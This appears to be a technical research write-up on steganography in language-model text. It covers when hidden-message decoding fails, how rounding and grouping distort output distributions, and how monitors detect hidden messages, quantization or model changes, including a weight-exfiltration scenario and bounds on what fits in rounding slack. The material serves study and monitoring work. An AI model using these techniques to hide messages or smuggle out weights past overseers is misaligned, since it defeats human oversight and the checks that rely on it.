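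Suppose the encoder's model gives tokens a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.40. The program joins a and b (0.39), then joins this pair with c (0.60), so the top of the tree separates d from the other three tokens. The decoder's model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.39. Here a and b add up to 0.40, more than d's 0.39, so the program joins c with d, and the top of the tree separates a and b from c and d.

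Suppose the smaller branch always comes first on the scale and the shared random number is 0.1. To send a 0, the encoder uses 0.1 and arrives at d. The decoder finds d in the second branch, which only the shifted number 0.6 could have selected, so it reads a 1. At the next fork, between c and d, it may read a second bit that the encoder never sent, which would shift every later bit of the message by one place. Moving one percentage point of probability from d to a is enough to cause these errors. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given position, so near ties between branches are common.

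These failures don't help the monitor, because they happen after the encoder has sent the text. The encoder's reaction to a failure might reveal something, for example if it posts a second comment with the same hidden message. That comment is as safe as the first if the encoder uses fresh random numbers. If it reused the same prompt, key and random numbers, it would post the same comment twice.

### Running both sides in 64-bit arithmetic

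A possible remedy is to make the differences too small to affect decoding. Fleshman, Bauer, Howes and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* that both sides compute in 64-bit numbers, although they did not claim that this would work for every pair of devices.

Fleshman tested this with arithmetic coding. When the software fell back to 32-bit numbers, decoding failed after 20 to 24 correct bits. This is consistent with the rule of thumb, because a 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and rounding errors spoil the last few. Once he removed the fallback, decoding failed after 5 to 7 correct bits in BF16, which has 8 significant digits.

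With the software corrected, the decoder recovered every message on both the H100 and the A6000, token by token and in one pass, and also when it processed the text in a batch with other texts. Fleshman ran these tests only on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters because of the memory that 64-bit numbers require.

The encoder and decoder both have to use 64-bit numbers. When only the encoder did, a decoder with 32-bit numbers recovered at most 0.5% of the messages, and decoders with BF16, 8-bit or 4-bit models recovered none. The method is also slow, taking 5.8 to 16.5 seconds to decode one message, compared with less than a tenth of a second for Fleshman's own scheme on models of the same size.

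Success on two GPUs does not guarantee success on others. A rough calculation gives an idea of the remaining risk. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits. If rounding errors again spoil the last two, the probabilities on the two computers differ by about $2^{-51}$. The coder in these experiments rounds positions on its scale to 32 binary digits, so the two computers disagree only if a rounding threshold happens to fall into this tiny gap. The chance of this is about

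$$2^{-51} \times 2^{32} = 2^{-19}$$

or one in 500,000 for each boundary. With two boundaries per token, about one text of 100 tokens in 2,600 would still contain a mismatch, and the message could fail if enough of it was left to decode. The true rate depends on the model and the software and could be much higher or lower.

### Changed settings and new model versions

Fleshman's decoding tests do not isolate a change of temperature, truncation rule or model version, so the effects described here follow from the interval argument, not from an experiment.

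In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 raised one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.8235. If only the decoder uses the lower temperature, the boundary between the two tokens moves by 0.0235, which leaves about five correct bits.

Truncation stretches the intervals of the remaining tokens. If the encoder removes the least likely 1% of the probability and the decoder does not, a boundary at 0.750 for the decoder is at 0.758 for the encoder, and the decoder recovers about seven bits correctly. If top-p sampling at 0.9 removes a tenth of the probability, the same boundary moves to 0.833, and the decoder recovers only three or four bits. If the decoder truncates and the encoder does not, the decoder will eventually encounter a token that has no interval. Decoding has normally failed by then, but the missing interval at least shows that something is wrong.

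The closest measured case to a new model version is the smaller model from the same family, where no message survived. A minor update may change the probabilities much less, but one that moves only 5% of the probability at each token would still leave no more than about four bits of the message. Decoding requires both sides to use the same version, which need not be the current one. A decoder who keeps the old weights, software and GPU can still read a text long after the provider has replaced the model.

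A wrong setting is easier to correct than a rounding difference. People usually set the temperature to a round number such as 0.8, so a decoder who does not know it can try the likely values one after another. The decoder can recognize the right one by using the authentication tag that Bauer and colleagues include in each message for other purposes. This tag is a five-byte check value computed from the message and the secret key, and a wrong temperature would produce a valid one about once in a trillion attempts. The decoder has no comparable list of likely values to try for the rounding errors of an unknown GPU with an unknown batch.

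Some newer schemes, including Fleshman's own, decode without matching probabilities, so only certain schemes require the encoder and decoder to agree exactly.

### When the decoder splits the text differently

Decoding can also fail even if both computers calculate identical probabilities. This happens when the decoder's tokenizer splits the text into different tokens than the encoder used, as in the earlier example of "anything".

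Nozaki and Murawaki (2022), in *Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography*, measured how often the decoder's tokenizer splits a text differently from the encoder's. They used GPT-2 models to generate 10,000 texts in each of three languages, with 64 random bits hidden in each text. The splits differed in 6.25% of the Japanese texts, 3.89% of the Russian ones and 1.18% of the English ones. Japanese does not put spaces between words, which leaves more ways to divide a sentence. Bauer and colleagues found a rate of 12.5% in their system, which also used GPT-2, but their messages were built differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They also found that the rate rises with the length of the message, the temperature and the number of tokens that top-k sampling allows.

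The effect of length is clearest in measurements by Yan and Murawaki (2025) in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*. They had three 7-billion-parameter models write 1,000 ordinary texts of each length, then retokenized the texts. The table shows how many texts produced a different sequence of tokens.

| Length of text | Llama 2 (English) | Swallow (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
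|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 tokens | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 tokens | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of tokens were affected at every text length, but a longer text is more likely to contain at least one of them. If each stretch of 100 tokens from Llama 2 independently has a 17.7% chance of containing an ambiguous split, a 400-token text has a 54% chance of containing one, close to the measured 53%.

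Many ambiguities also disappear as the text continues. Some Japanese and Chinese characters take up more than one token, and the tokenizer treats a text that stops partway through such a character differently from one that includes all of it. Of the tokens that caused a difference when the model produced them, 82% for Swallow and 88% for Qwen2.5 no longer did so at the end of the text. For Llama 2 the figure was only 9%, partly because the model produced special markers for the start and end of a text, which caused lasting differences under the tokenizer's default settings. When Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages with arithmetic coding, the decoder failed on about 10% of them with Llama 2, 5% with Swallow and 7% with Qwen2.5.

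These rates are far below the near-total losses from a different GPU, but a wrong split is just as destructive once it occurs, because it changes the probabilities at every later position. If the scheme uses one shared random number per token, the decoder also falls out of step with the encoder's random numbers. When Qi and colleagues tested Discop on texts of 100 tokens, between 1.8% and 2.8% of the message bits were wrong in English and between 1.7% and 6.3% in Chinese. The errors are concentrated in a few texts that lose everything after the first wrong split, while most texts arrive intact. Both Qi and colleagues and Nozaki and Murawaki therefore dismiss ordinary error-correcting codes, which work well against occasional wrong bits but not when the whole rest of a message is random.

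Fleshman's 100% success rate for replay on the same GPU suggests that his comparison avoided this problem, because otherwise a few messages should have failed.

Nozaki and Murawaki propose one remedy for decoding failures, which is to remove a token from the list of candidates if it forms the beginning of another candidate. For example, they remove "any" if "anything" is also on the list. This eliminated all decoding failures and reduced the number of hidden bits per token by less than 10%. But the encoder now avoids tokens that the model would sometimes have chosen, which distorts the distribution that the monitor sees.

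Bauer and colleagues handle the problem in the decoder, without changing the text. If the tokenizer's own split doesn't yield a valid message, the decoder follows several likely splits in parallel and uses the authentication tag to recognize the right one. This search takes computing time and can miss the correct split if the decoder follows too few, but it cannot affect secrecy because it happens after the encoder has sent the text.

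SyncPool, the method of Qi and colleagues, changes the encoder without changing the probabilities. It puts tokens that could be confused with one another into a common pool. The message selects a pool, and a random number that both sides can compute from the key selects the token within it. The decoder only has to recognize the pool from the text and can then work out the token. In the experiments, this removed all errors, but it also reduced capacity, because the choice within a pool carries no message bits. With 256 candidates per position, hidden bits per token fell from 3.99 to 3.05 in Chinese and from 1.81 to 0.39 in English.

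SyncPool still requires the decoder to compute the same probabilities as the encoder, both to recognize what the pool stands for and to draw the same token from it. If the decoder ran on a different GPU, SyncPool would fail along with the underlying scheme. 64-bit arithmetic, in turn, doesn't help if the decoder reads "any" and "thing" as a single token. A bit-exact scheme that sends plain text between different computers therefore has to address both mismatched probabilities and ambiguous tokenization.

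## Departures that a scheme introduces by itself: rounding, grouping and text endings

A flaw in the hiding program can change the distribution of the texts that the monitor sees, unlike a mismatch on the decoder's side. This can happen even if the encoder runs exactly the right model, because the program must still use the model's probabilities to choose each token. In that case, $P_{\text{enc}}$ equals $P_{\text{ref}}$, but $P_{\text{steg}}$ differs from both.

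### Rounding to whole slots

An arithmetic coder can in theory divide the scale from 0 to 1 as finely as it needs to, but Ziegler and colleagues note that a simple implementation soon runs out of precision. They therefore use binary fractions of a fixed length. A 12-bit scale has 4,096 slots, and each token must get a whole number of them.

Rounding barely changes the probabilities of likely tokens. If tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they get 410, 819, 1,229 and 1,638 of the 4,096 slots. The divergence is about 0.00000007 nats per token, so by the $3/\delta$ rule a monitor would need more than 40 million tokens to detect it.

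If the roughly 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 share 4,096 slots, most are too unlikely to get one. Ding and colleagues describe how the published code for arithmetic coding and Meteor handles this in five steps, which they call "cutoff-rescale-round-remove-add". The program cuts off tokens too unlikely to fill a slot, rescales the rest, and rounds each to a whole number of slots. If the total is then too large, it removes tokens, starting with the least likely. If the total is too small, it gives the spare slots to the most likely token.

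With five tokens and a scale of only 16 slots, the first four tokens have 7, 4, 2 and 2 slots after rounding, so the program gives the spare slot to the first token.

| Model's probability | Slots | Probability in the stegotext |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.26 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 0.11 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The last token can never appear, as if the encoder had truncated the distribution. A program that gave every token at least one slot would instead make very rare tokens too likely. On a 12-bit scale, a token with a true probability of $2^{-32}$ would appear about a million times too often.

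Finer rounding reduces the problem. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman calculates that 32-bit arithmetic coding on Qwen2.5 can never select certain tokens, whose total probability at each position is 0.0000017. A monitor who waits for such tokens would have to read about 1.8 million tokens before their absence became significant at the 5% level.

Ding and colleagues point out that the message causes a second rounding error in arithmetic coding. A message of $l$ encrypted bits has $2^l$ equally likely values, so the probability of every text is a multiple of $2^{-l}$. With a three-bit message, the eight possible numbers are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 0.875. One of them falls into a's interval, two into b's, two into c's and three into d's, so the tokens appear with probabilities of 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375. Padding the message with extra bits reduces the error, but only an infinitely long message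 would eliminate it.

*Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the encoder keeps only the most likely tokens but adjusts their number at each step to keep the distortion below a threshold. If the thresholds shrink fast enough, the total distortion stays bounded however long the text becomes. For example, an encoder that removes at most 1/n² percent of the probability at the nth token changes the distribution of the whole text by a total variation distance of less than 1.7%. However, such an encoder must soon include almost the entire vocabulary, which brings back the precision problem.

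### Groups of nearly equal probability

Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, hides bits in the choice of a group of tokens. The encoder sorts the tokens into $2^r$ groups with total probabilities as equal as possible. It uses the next $r$ encrypted bits to select a group, then draws a token from that group at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

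This is exact only if the groups are perfectly balanced. The tokens a, b, c and d happen to allow this, because a and d add up to 0.5, and so do b and c. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.45, the best the encoder can do is 0.55 and 0.45. The message still selects each group half of the time, so every token in the first group becomes a little too rare and every token in the second a little too common. If $P(G)$ is the true probability of group $G$, the divergence is

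$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{steg}}) = \sum_G P(G)\,\log_2\big(2^r P(G)\big)$$

or about 0.007 bits in this example. A monitor could detect it in roughly 600 tokens. With thousands of token probabilities to divide up, an exact balance is almost impossible.

Schemes that directly use Huffman codes distort the distribution more. They give each token a codeword and send the token whose codeword matches the next message bits. A codeword of $n$ bits matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so every token's probability becomes a power of one half. The original four tokens would appear with probabilities of 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, a divergence of about 0.05 bits. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma*, list poor security among the drawbacks of such schemes.

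Discop also uses a Huffman tree, but only to decide the order of its choices. At each fork, the encoder checks where the shared random number would lead for a 0 and for a 1. If both lead to the same branch, it takes that branch and keeps the bit for later. With branch probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, this happens at one fork in ten. The imbalance reduces capacity somewhat but doesn't change the distribution.

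### The divergences measured for earlier schemes

Ding and colleagues compared ADG, Meteor and Discop on GPT-2. For each top-p setting, they took 100 film reviews and had the model continue the first three sentences of each for 100 tokens. At each token, they calculated the divergence between the model's distribution and the one the hiding scheme used. The table gives the averages in bits per token. The sorted version of Meteor rearranges the tokens to hide more bits.

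| Top-p | ADG | Meteor | Meteor, sorted | Discop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.0557 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.0102 | 0.0082 | 0.0093 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0109 | 0.0034 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.0120 | 0.00066 | 0.00056 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.0131 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000011 | 0 |

At these rates, a monitor who knows both distributions needs roughly 330 to 550 tokens to detect ADG. ADG's divergence rises slightly as top-p increases to include more tokens, probably because the encoder then forms more groups. Over the same range, the number of hidden bits per token rises from 3.07 to 5.39.

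Meteor's results vary far more. The monitor would need about 80 tokens at a top-p of 0.80 but about 4 million with no truncation. Rounding alone can hardly explain this, since truncation leaves fewer candidates with more slots for each, which should make rounding errors smaller. Ding and colleagues also attribute the divergence to the implementation. The worst single step had a divergence of 9 bits, so token probabilities at that step were typically off by a factor of about 500. A bug in how the program combines truncation with the slots would fit this pattern better than ordinary rounding.

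The finite average divergences for Meteor also cannot fully reflect missing tokens, because cutting off a possible token makes the divergence infinite.

### Whether Meteor is provably secure

Papers disagree about whether Meteor is provably secure. *STEALTH* lists it among the provably secure schemes, along with iMEC and Discop. Ding and colleagues write that Meteor damages the original distribution and cannot achieve the expected security. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) call it provably secure but also say that it slightly alters the probabilities.

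The two sides use different definitions. *STEALTH* follows the computational definition of Hopper and colleagues, which tolerates negligible errors. Ding and colleagues and Yan and Murawaki require Cachin's KL divergence to be zero, so a scheme with any rounding fails their definition.

The definitions alone don't settle the matter, because a divergence of 0.05 bits per token fails both. Even the tiny divergence that remains without truncation is not negligible, because a longer key would not reduce it. Ding and colleagues make the same objection to padding in arithmetic coding, where the error shrinks with message length, not key length.

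The remaining disagreement is about whether "Meteor" means the algorithm or the program. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. If a program rounds every boundary on the scale to the nearest slot and cuts off no tokens, the total variation distance from the model's distribution is at most about 0.000006 per token with 32-bit numbers, and less than $10^{-34}$ with 128-bit numbers. So the algorithm can meet the computational definition if the precision grows with the key length. But a proof for the algorithm does not cover a program that cuts off tokens and moves their probability elsewhere.

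### Where the text ends

A language model ends a text by drawing an end marker, which has a probability at every position like any other token. Fleshman points out that arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop instead stop when the message bits run out, and that iMEC stops when the decoder would be confident enough of the message. In Discop's published pseudocode, the main loop runs until the end of the message.

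A text that stops mid-sentence may follow the model's distribution perfectly at every token except the last. If the end marker had a probability of one in 10,000 at that point, the ending alone is stronger evidence of a hidden message than thousands of tokens with slightly rounded probabilities. The measurements on GPT-2 could not reveal this problem because they compared distributions token by token in fixed-length texts. An abrupt ending would be less suspicious where innocent texts also have a fixed length, as under a strict character limit.

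The encoder can fix the ending by sampling ordinary text after the message, which carries none of the message itself, until it samples the end marker. In Fleshman's scheme, every token up to the natural ending helps the decoder, so the encoder doesn't need separate padding. But a comment can end too early, and the encoder then has to continue in another one.

The number of comments can then leak information to the monitor, because it may depend on the secret key. Of 600 messages in Fleshman's experiments, 37 needed a second comment and none needed a third. He shows that an encoder who stops as soon as the message is complete gives the monitor an advantage of at most 6%, the share of messages that needed a second comment. Always posting two comments would avoid this leak, and would have delivered all 600 messages.

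### Counting very unlikely tokens

Cao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Breaking the "Provable Security"*, test for the tokens that a coarse scale can never select. The monitor runs the model on a collection of texts and counts the tokens in them whose probability is below a threshold such as $2^{-24}$, or about one in 17 million. At each position, the monitor also adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary that are below the threshold. The sum over all positions is the number of such tokens that honest sampling should produce on average.

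If the expected number is $E$ and the actual number is $N$, the score is approximately

$$z = \frac{E-N}{\sqrt{E}}$$

because rare, nearly independent events vary by about the square root of their expected number. A positive score means that unlikely tokens are missing, which is the sign that Cao, Wang and Hu look for. A negative score means that there are too many of them.

Fleshman ran the test on comments from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. He used about 880,000 tokens of his own scheme's stegotexts and as many from each of two honest samplers: the standard routine of a widely used software library and the exponential race with fresh random numbers. He also included texts from arithmetic coding at three levels of precision.

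| Kind of text | Below $2^{-16}$ | Below $2^{-24}$ | Below $2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman's scheme | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest, exponential race | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, standard sampler | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test detects 12-bit coding at every threshold and 16-bit coding only at the lowest. The 32-bit result is borderline. About one of the 18 scores would be at least 1.9 from zero by chance, so the 16-bit detection and the 32-bit result are weak evidence.

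The clear detections of arithmetic coding are all negative, so these texts contained too many unlikely tokens. A plausible cause is that the coder gave some very unlikely tokens a whole slot. Coarse precision seems to either remove or inflate the tail, depending on how a program treats tokens too unlikely to fill a slot.

At the lowest threshold, $2^{-32}$, a few tokens can produce a very large score. Honest sampling should yield fewer than two tokens with probabilities below it in 880,000, so a score of −18.5 needs at most about 26 of them. Because so few are expected, a missing tail is hard to detect at this threshold: a sampler that never produced such a token would score only 1.3. At $2^{-24}$, where about 74 are expected, a completely missing tail would score 8.6.

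Fleshman's own scheme passes the test at all three thresholds. It compares scores for individual tokens instead of dividing up a scale, so very unlikely tokens keep their probability. On Qwen2.5, the tokens it can never select have a total probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-17}$ per generated token, which is far too small to show up in any such count.

### Detectors with and without the model

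The counting test works only for a monitor who can calculate the model's probabilities. Fleshman also trained four detectors that use only the text. Three were neural networks from earlier research on detecting hidden messages, and the fourth was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that he fine-tuned for the task. He measured their success by the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen stegotext higher than a randomly chosen innocent text, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

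None of the four detectors could distinguish his scheme's comments from honest ones. RoBERTa, the strongest, scored between 0.498 and 0.507 against the standard sampler, with 2,000 comments of each kind per model family. This result alone is weak evidence that the scheme is undetectable, because the same detectors also struggled to detect 12-bit arithmetic coding. RoBERTa scored 0.585 on Llama and 0.570 on Qwen, but its 0.515 on Gemma was not significantly better than guessing. Two of the other three never detected 12-bit coding. Fleshman had only 200 texts per class for this comparison, so the small sample may explain some of the detectors' weakness.

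A second group of detectors had access to the model. For every token, they used its probability, its rank among all candidates, the entropy of the distribution and a random point within the token's stretch of the interval from 0 to 1. Under honest sampling these points are uniformly distributed, so an uneven distribution reveals that a program has given some tokens too much or too little of the interval. These detectors detected 12-bit coding in all three model families, with an AUC of up to 0.67. On Fleshman's scheme they scored between 0.48 and 0.52, no better than on two kinds of honest text.

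Knowing the model helps the monitor because rounding errors are deviations from the model's probabilities. Innocent texts also contain odd words, so a reader without the model can't conclude much from seeing one. The monitor can use the model to calculate how improbable each word is and how many such words to expect in innocent text. Even so, with an AUC of 0.67, the monitor's judgment of any single comment remains quite uncertain.

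### The honest sampler's own errors

The counting test flags the standard sampler at two thresholds, with scores of 3.7 and 6.4, even though the sampler's output contains no hidden message. The score of 6.4 is for the threshold $2^{-24}$, where only about 19 unlikely tokens appeared instead of the 74 expected from the model's probabilities.

Fleshman traces the deficit to the sampler's arithmetic. The sampler gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 by adding up the token probabilities in 32-bit floating-point numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $2^{-24}$ apart. If the running total is 0.75, adding a token with probability $2^{-26}$ leaves it at 0.75, so the token's stretch has no length and no random number can select it.

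In their comparison, Ding and colleagues report a divergence of zero for ordinary random sampling because their method uses the distribution passed to the sampler and assumes that the sampler draws from it exactly. The zeros for Discop depend on the same assumption.

The cover distribution is what the innocent software produces, including these errors. If innocent texts come from the standard sampler, an encoder that samples from the model's probabilities more accurately produces too many unlikely tokens. The table suggests that Fleshman's stegotexts contained about 60 tokens below $2^{-24}$, compared with about 19 for the standard sampler. A monitor using only this difference would need very roughly 100,000 tokens to tell an exact sampler from the standard one. The detectors that judged single comments could not have noticed it, because only about one comment in a hundred contained such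 a token. Fleshman's security proof does not cover the difference either, because it defines honest text as drawn exactly from the model's calculated probabilities.

A monitor can make the corresponding mistake by calculating the expected number of unlikely tokens from the model's probabilities. The monitor will then accuse ordinary people who use the standard sampler of hiding messages. To avoid this, the monitor has to reproduce the sampler's arithmetic or calibrate the test on texts known to be innocent.

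If an encoder keeps the standard routine and supplies only the random numbers, at the same precision, it has the same flaw and cannot produce the tokens that honest users never get.

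## Detecting a changed model, precision or sampling setting from its output

Someone who pays to use a language model over the internet cannot see which version of it is running. The provider may have switched to 4-bit weights to save money, or its software may have a bug. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

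Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare a service's output with a trusted copy of the model. These tests also indicate how soon a monitor would notice an encoder with the wrong weights, precision or settings. Their power depends mostly on what the monitor has besides the text, such as the model's log-probabilities, the random seed or numbers from inside the model.

### Text alone, and text with a copy of the model

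A monitor that can't see the model's probabilities can still compare two collections of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, and counts the positions where the replies differ. If replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source do, the two distributions are probably different.

Detecting a change this way takes a lot of text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ran the test on 290 altered versions of five models. With about 20,000 output tokens per comparison, the average AUC was 0.67. For models altered by deleting weights, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 only if half of the weights were gone.

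A monitor with the reference model and the prompt can also calculate a text's cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is each token's probability under the reference. A 4-bit copy tends to choose tokens that the original considers less likely, so its cross-entropy is higher. The encoder can correct this by lowering the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 model to 0.89, its cross-entropy returned to the reference value, and the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing.

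Two distributions can match on one average and still differ. A monitor who also had the 4-bit copy and knew its temperature could tell the texts apart by adding up the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities. Matching the average works against a monitor who has only the reference model and does not know what kind of change to look for.

### Replaying the draw with the same seed

Token-DiFR, the main test that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also uses the random seed. A seed is the number from which a program calculates all its "random" numbers, so a monitor with the seed can repeat every draw. The monitor also needs the text, the prompt, the weights, the sampling settings and the exact sampling procedure.

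The test is designed for Gumbel-max sampling, which is the exponential race in another form. For every token $i$, the program calculates a noise value $g_i$ from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature $T$ and adds it to the model's score $\ell_i$. The token with the highest total wins. If the reply contains token $y$ at some position, the monitor calculates

$$\text{departure} = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_y + T g_y)$$

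Suppose the temperature is 1, the model gives tokens a and b scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them noise values of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the monitor predicts b. The departure is 0 if the reply contains b and 0.3 if it contains a.

Small departures can come from rounding errors. If b's noise value were 0.82, its total would be 2.32, just above a's 2.30. A shift of 0.063, the median difference that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types, could make a the winner on the provider's computer. The monitor would then record a departure of 0.02. A wrong seed often produces departures of 1 or more, but rounding errors rarely do.

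If top-k or top-p sampling should have excluded the token, the departure is infinite, and the monitor replaces it with a fixed maximum. The monitor then averages the departures over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs. It computes all the scores in one pass over the finished text. Each draw uses the actual tokens in that text, so an early mismatch does not affect later positions.

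### Results for quantization and sampling settings

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The reference settings were BF16 precision, a temperature of 1, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 50. The honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, singly and in groups of four, and two software packages. The table shows the departures from the reference settings for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The 8-bit cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens as 8-bit numbers but leaves the weights unchanged.

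| Run | Tokens that the reference excludes | Average departure | Departure exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, five set-ups | 0.04–0.05% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.29% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.92% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.85% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 0.00% | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Wrong seed | 0.04% | 0.51 | 5.58 |

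Raising the temperature to 1.1 hardly changes the departures, because it makes each noise value only a tenth larger. But it also moves probability to less likely tokens, so top-p sampling keeps more of them, and the text contains about twenty times as many tokens that the reference excludes. With top-p lowered to 0.85, the text never contains a token that the reference excludes, but at some positions the seed selects a token that the stricter setting has removed.

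Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models to test. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its weights, and a tiny rounding error can change which part. The table gives the AUC for batches of tokens drawn at random from a run. The numbers in brackets are the AUC over only the thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, scaled so that guessing still scores about 0.5.

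| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 0.528 (0.499) | 0.9999 (0.998) |
| 300 | 0.9993 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.556 (0.498) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 0.624 (0.498) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.498) | 1.000 (1.000) |

The paper's main result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, covers all thresholds. A monitor who checks thousands of people can't accept many false alarms, so the number in brackets, which covers only thresholds with few false alarms, matters more. If the researchers used the standard rescaling, 0.977 means the monitor catches about 95% of the 4-bit batches on average over those thresholds, and 0.718 for the 8-bit cache at 1,000 tokens means about 44%.

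On this model, the averaged departures could not reveal the wrong temperature at a low false-alarm rate, even with 10,000 tokens. Cross-entropy detected it because a higher temperature directly raises the share of unlikely tokens. Token-DiFR also detected it with a few thousand tokens when the monitor used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the provider. On the two smaller models, Token-DiFR detected all the changes with at most a few thousand tokens, even across different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues report a similar token count for detecting 8-bit quantization, which an earlier test based on token ranks could not reliably detect.

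Detecting quantization takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR. Most of the difference comes from knowing the sampling seed, which removes the largest source of randomness. More than 98% of tokens in honest text are then exactly as expected, and almost every larger departure is informative. A monitor without the seed has to find a small bias among the large random swings of ordinary sampling.

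### Why a known seed exposes a hidden message

The result for the wrong seed also applies to an encoder that runs the reference model perfectly. The encoder takes its random numbers from the message instead of the seed, so its text looks like text from another seed to a monitor that has the right one. Token-DiFR detects this almost perfectly with 100 tokens. A monitor without the seed sees only text with exactly the right distribution.

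This doesn't contradict the proofs of perfect security, because they assume the monitor doesn't know the seed. Averaged over all seeds, innocent texts follow $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and a perfect scheme reproduces this distribution. For a known seed $s$, innocent texts follow $P_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)$, which puts almost all its probability on a single text.

In the four-token example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, if the monitor knows that the random number was 0.2, it knows that an honest program would send b. The encoder sends b only 20% of the time. Averaged over all random numbers, the encoder's token matches the expected one 30% of the time. The encoder could avoid every mismatch by always sending the expected token, but the text would then carry no message. Each token contains about 1.85 bits of randomness that a message can use if the monitor doesn't know the seed, but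 none if the monitor knows the seed and the arithmetic is exact.

The monitor must choose the seed itself or have a trusted record that fixes it before the encoder sees it. Otherwise, the encoder could use rejection sampling, trying different seeds until a reply carries the 8 bits it wants to send. This takes about 256 attempts on average, and the monitor would find every token correct.

A monitor outside the provider's data centre rarely has the seed. Someone who posts a comment under a news article doesn't publish the seed, for example, so a censor reading the comment must compare distributions instead. At temperature 0 the monitor doesn't need a seed, because the model always picks the most likely token, but then there is no randomness in which to hide a message.

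### How much a message can hide in rounding errors

Even with a known seed, rounding errors sometimes change the token an honest server produces, so the monitor has to accept more than one token at some positions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data an encoder can hide by choosing among the accepted tokens. In the paper's scenario, an attacker controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights in ordinary replies. The company records every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted computer replays a random sample of them.

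If the monitor accepts a set $A_t$ of tokens at position $t$, a reply of $n$ tokens that passes the check can carry at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. The reason is simple counting. An encoder that wants to escape detection has to send one of the texts that the monitor accepts, and a choice among $N$ texts carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. It makes no difference how clever the hiding method is or whether the decoder also knows the seed.

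In their experiments, rounding errors left the choice of token open at about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens. An encoder that could freely use every such choice would hide about 0.02 bits per token. The arithmetic coding in Fleshman's experiments hid 256-bit messages at nearly 1 bit per token.

The need to avoid false alarms raises the limit on how much data the encoder can hide. In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible suspicion score. If such tokens occur independently, a monitor who raised an alarm at each one would flag about 39% of honest 500-token replies. But if the monitor ignores 0.1% of tokens completely, the encoder can choose any token at those positions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each of these positions could carry about 17 bits, which adds another 0.017 bits per token on average.

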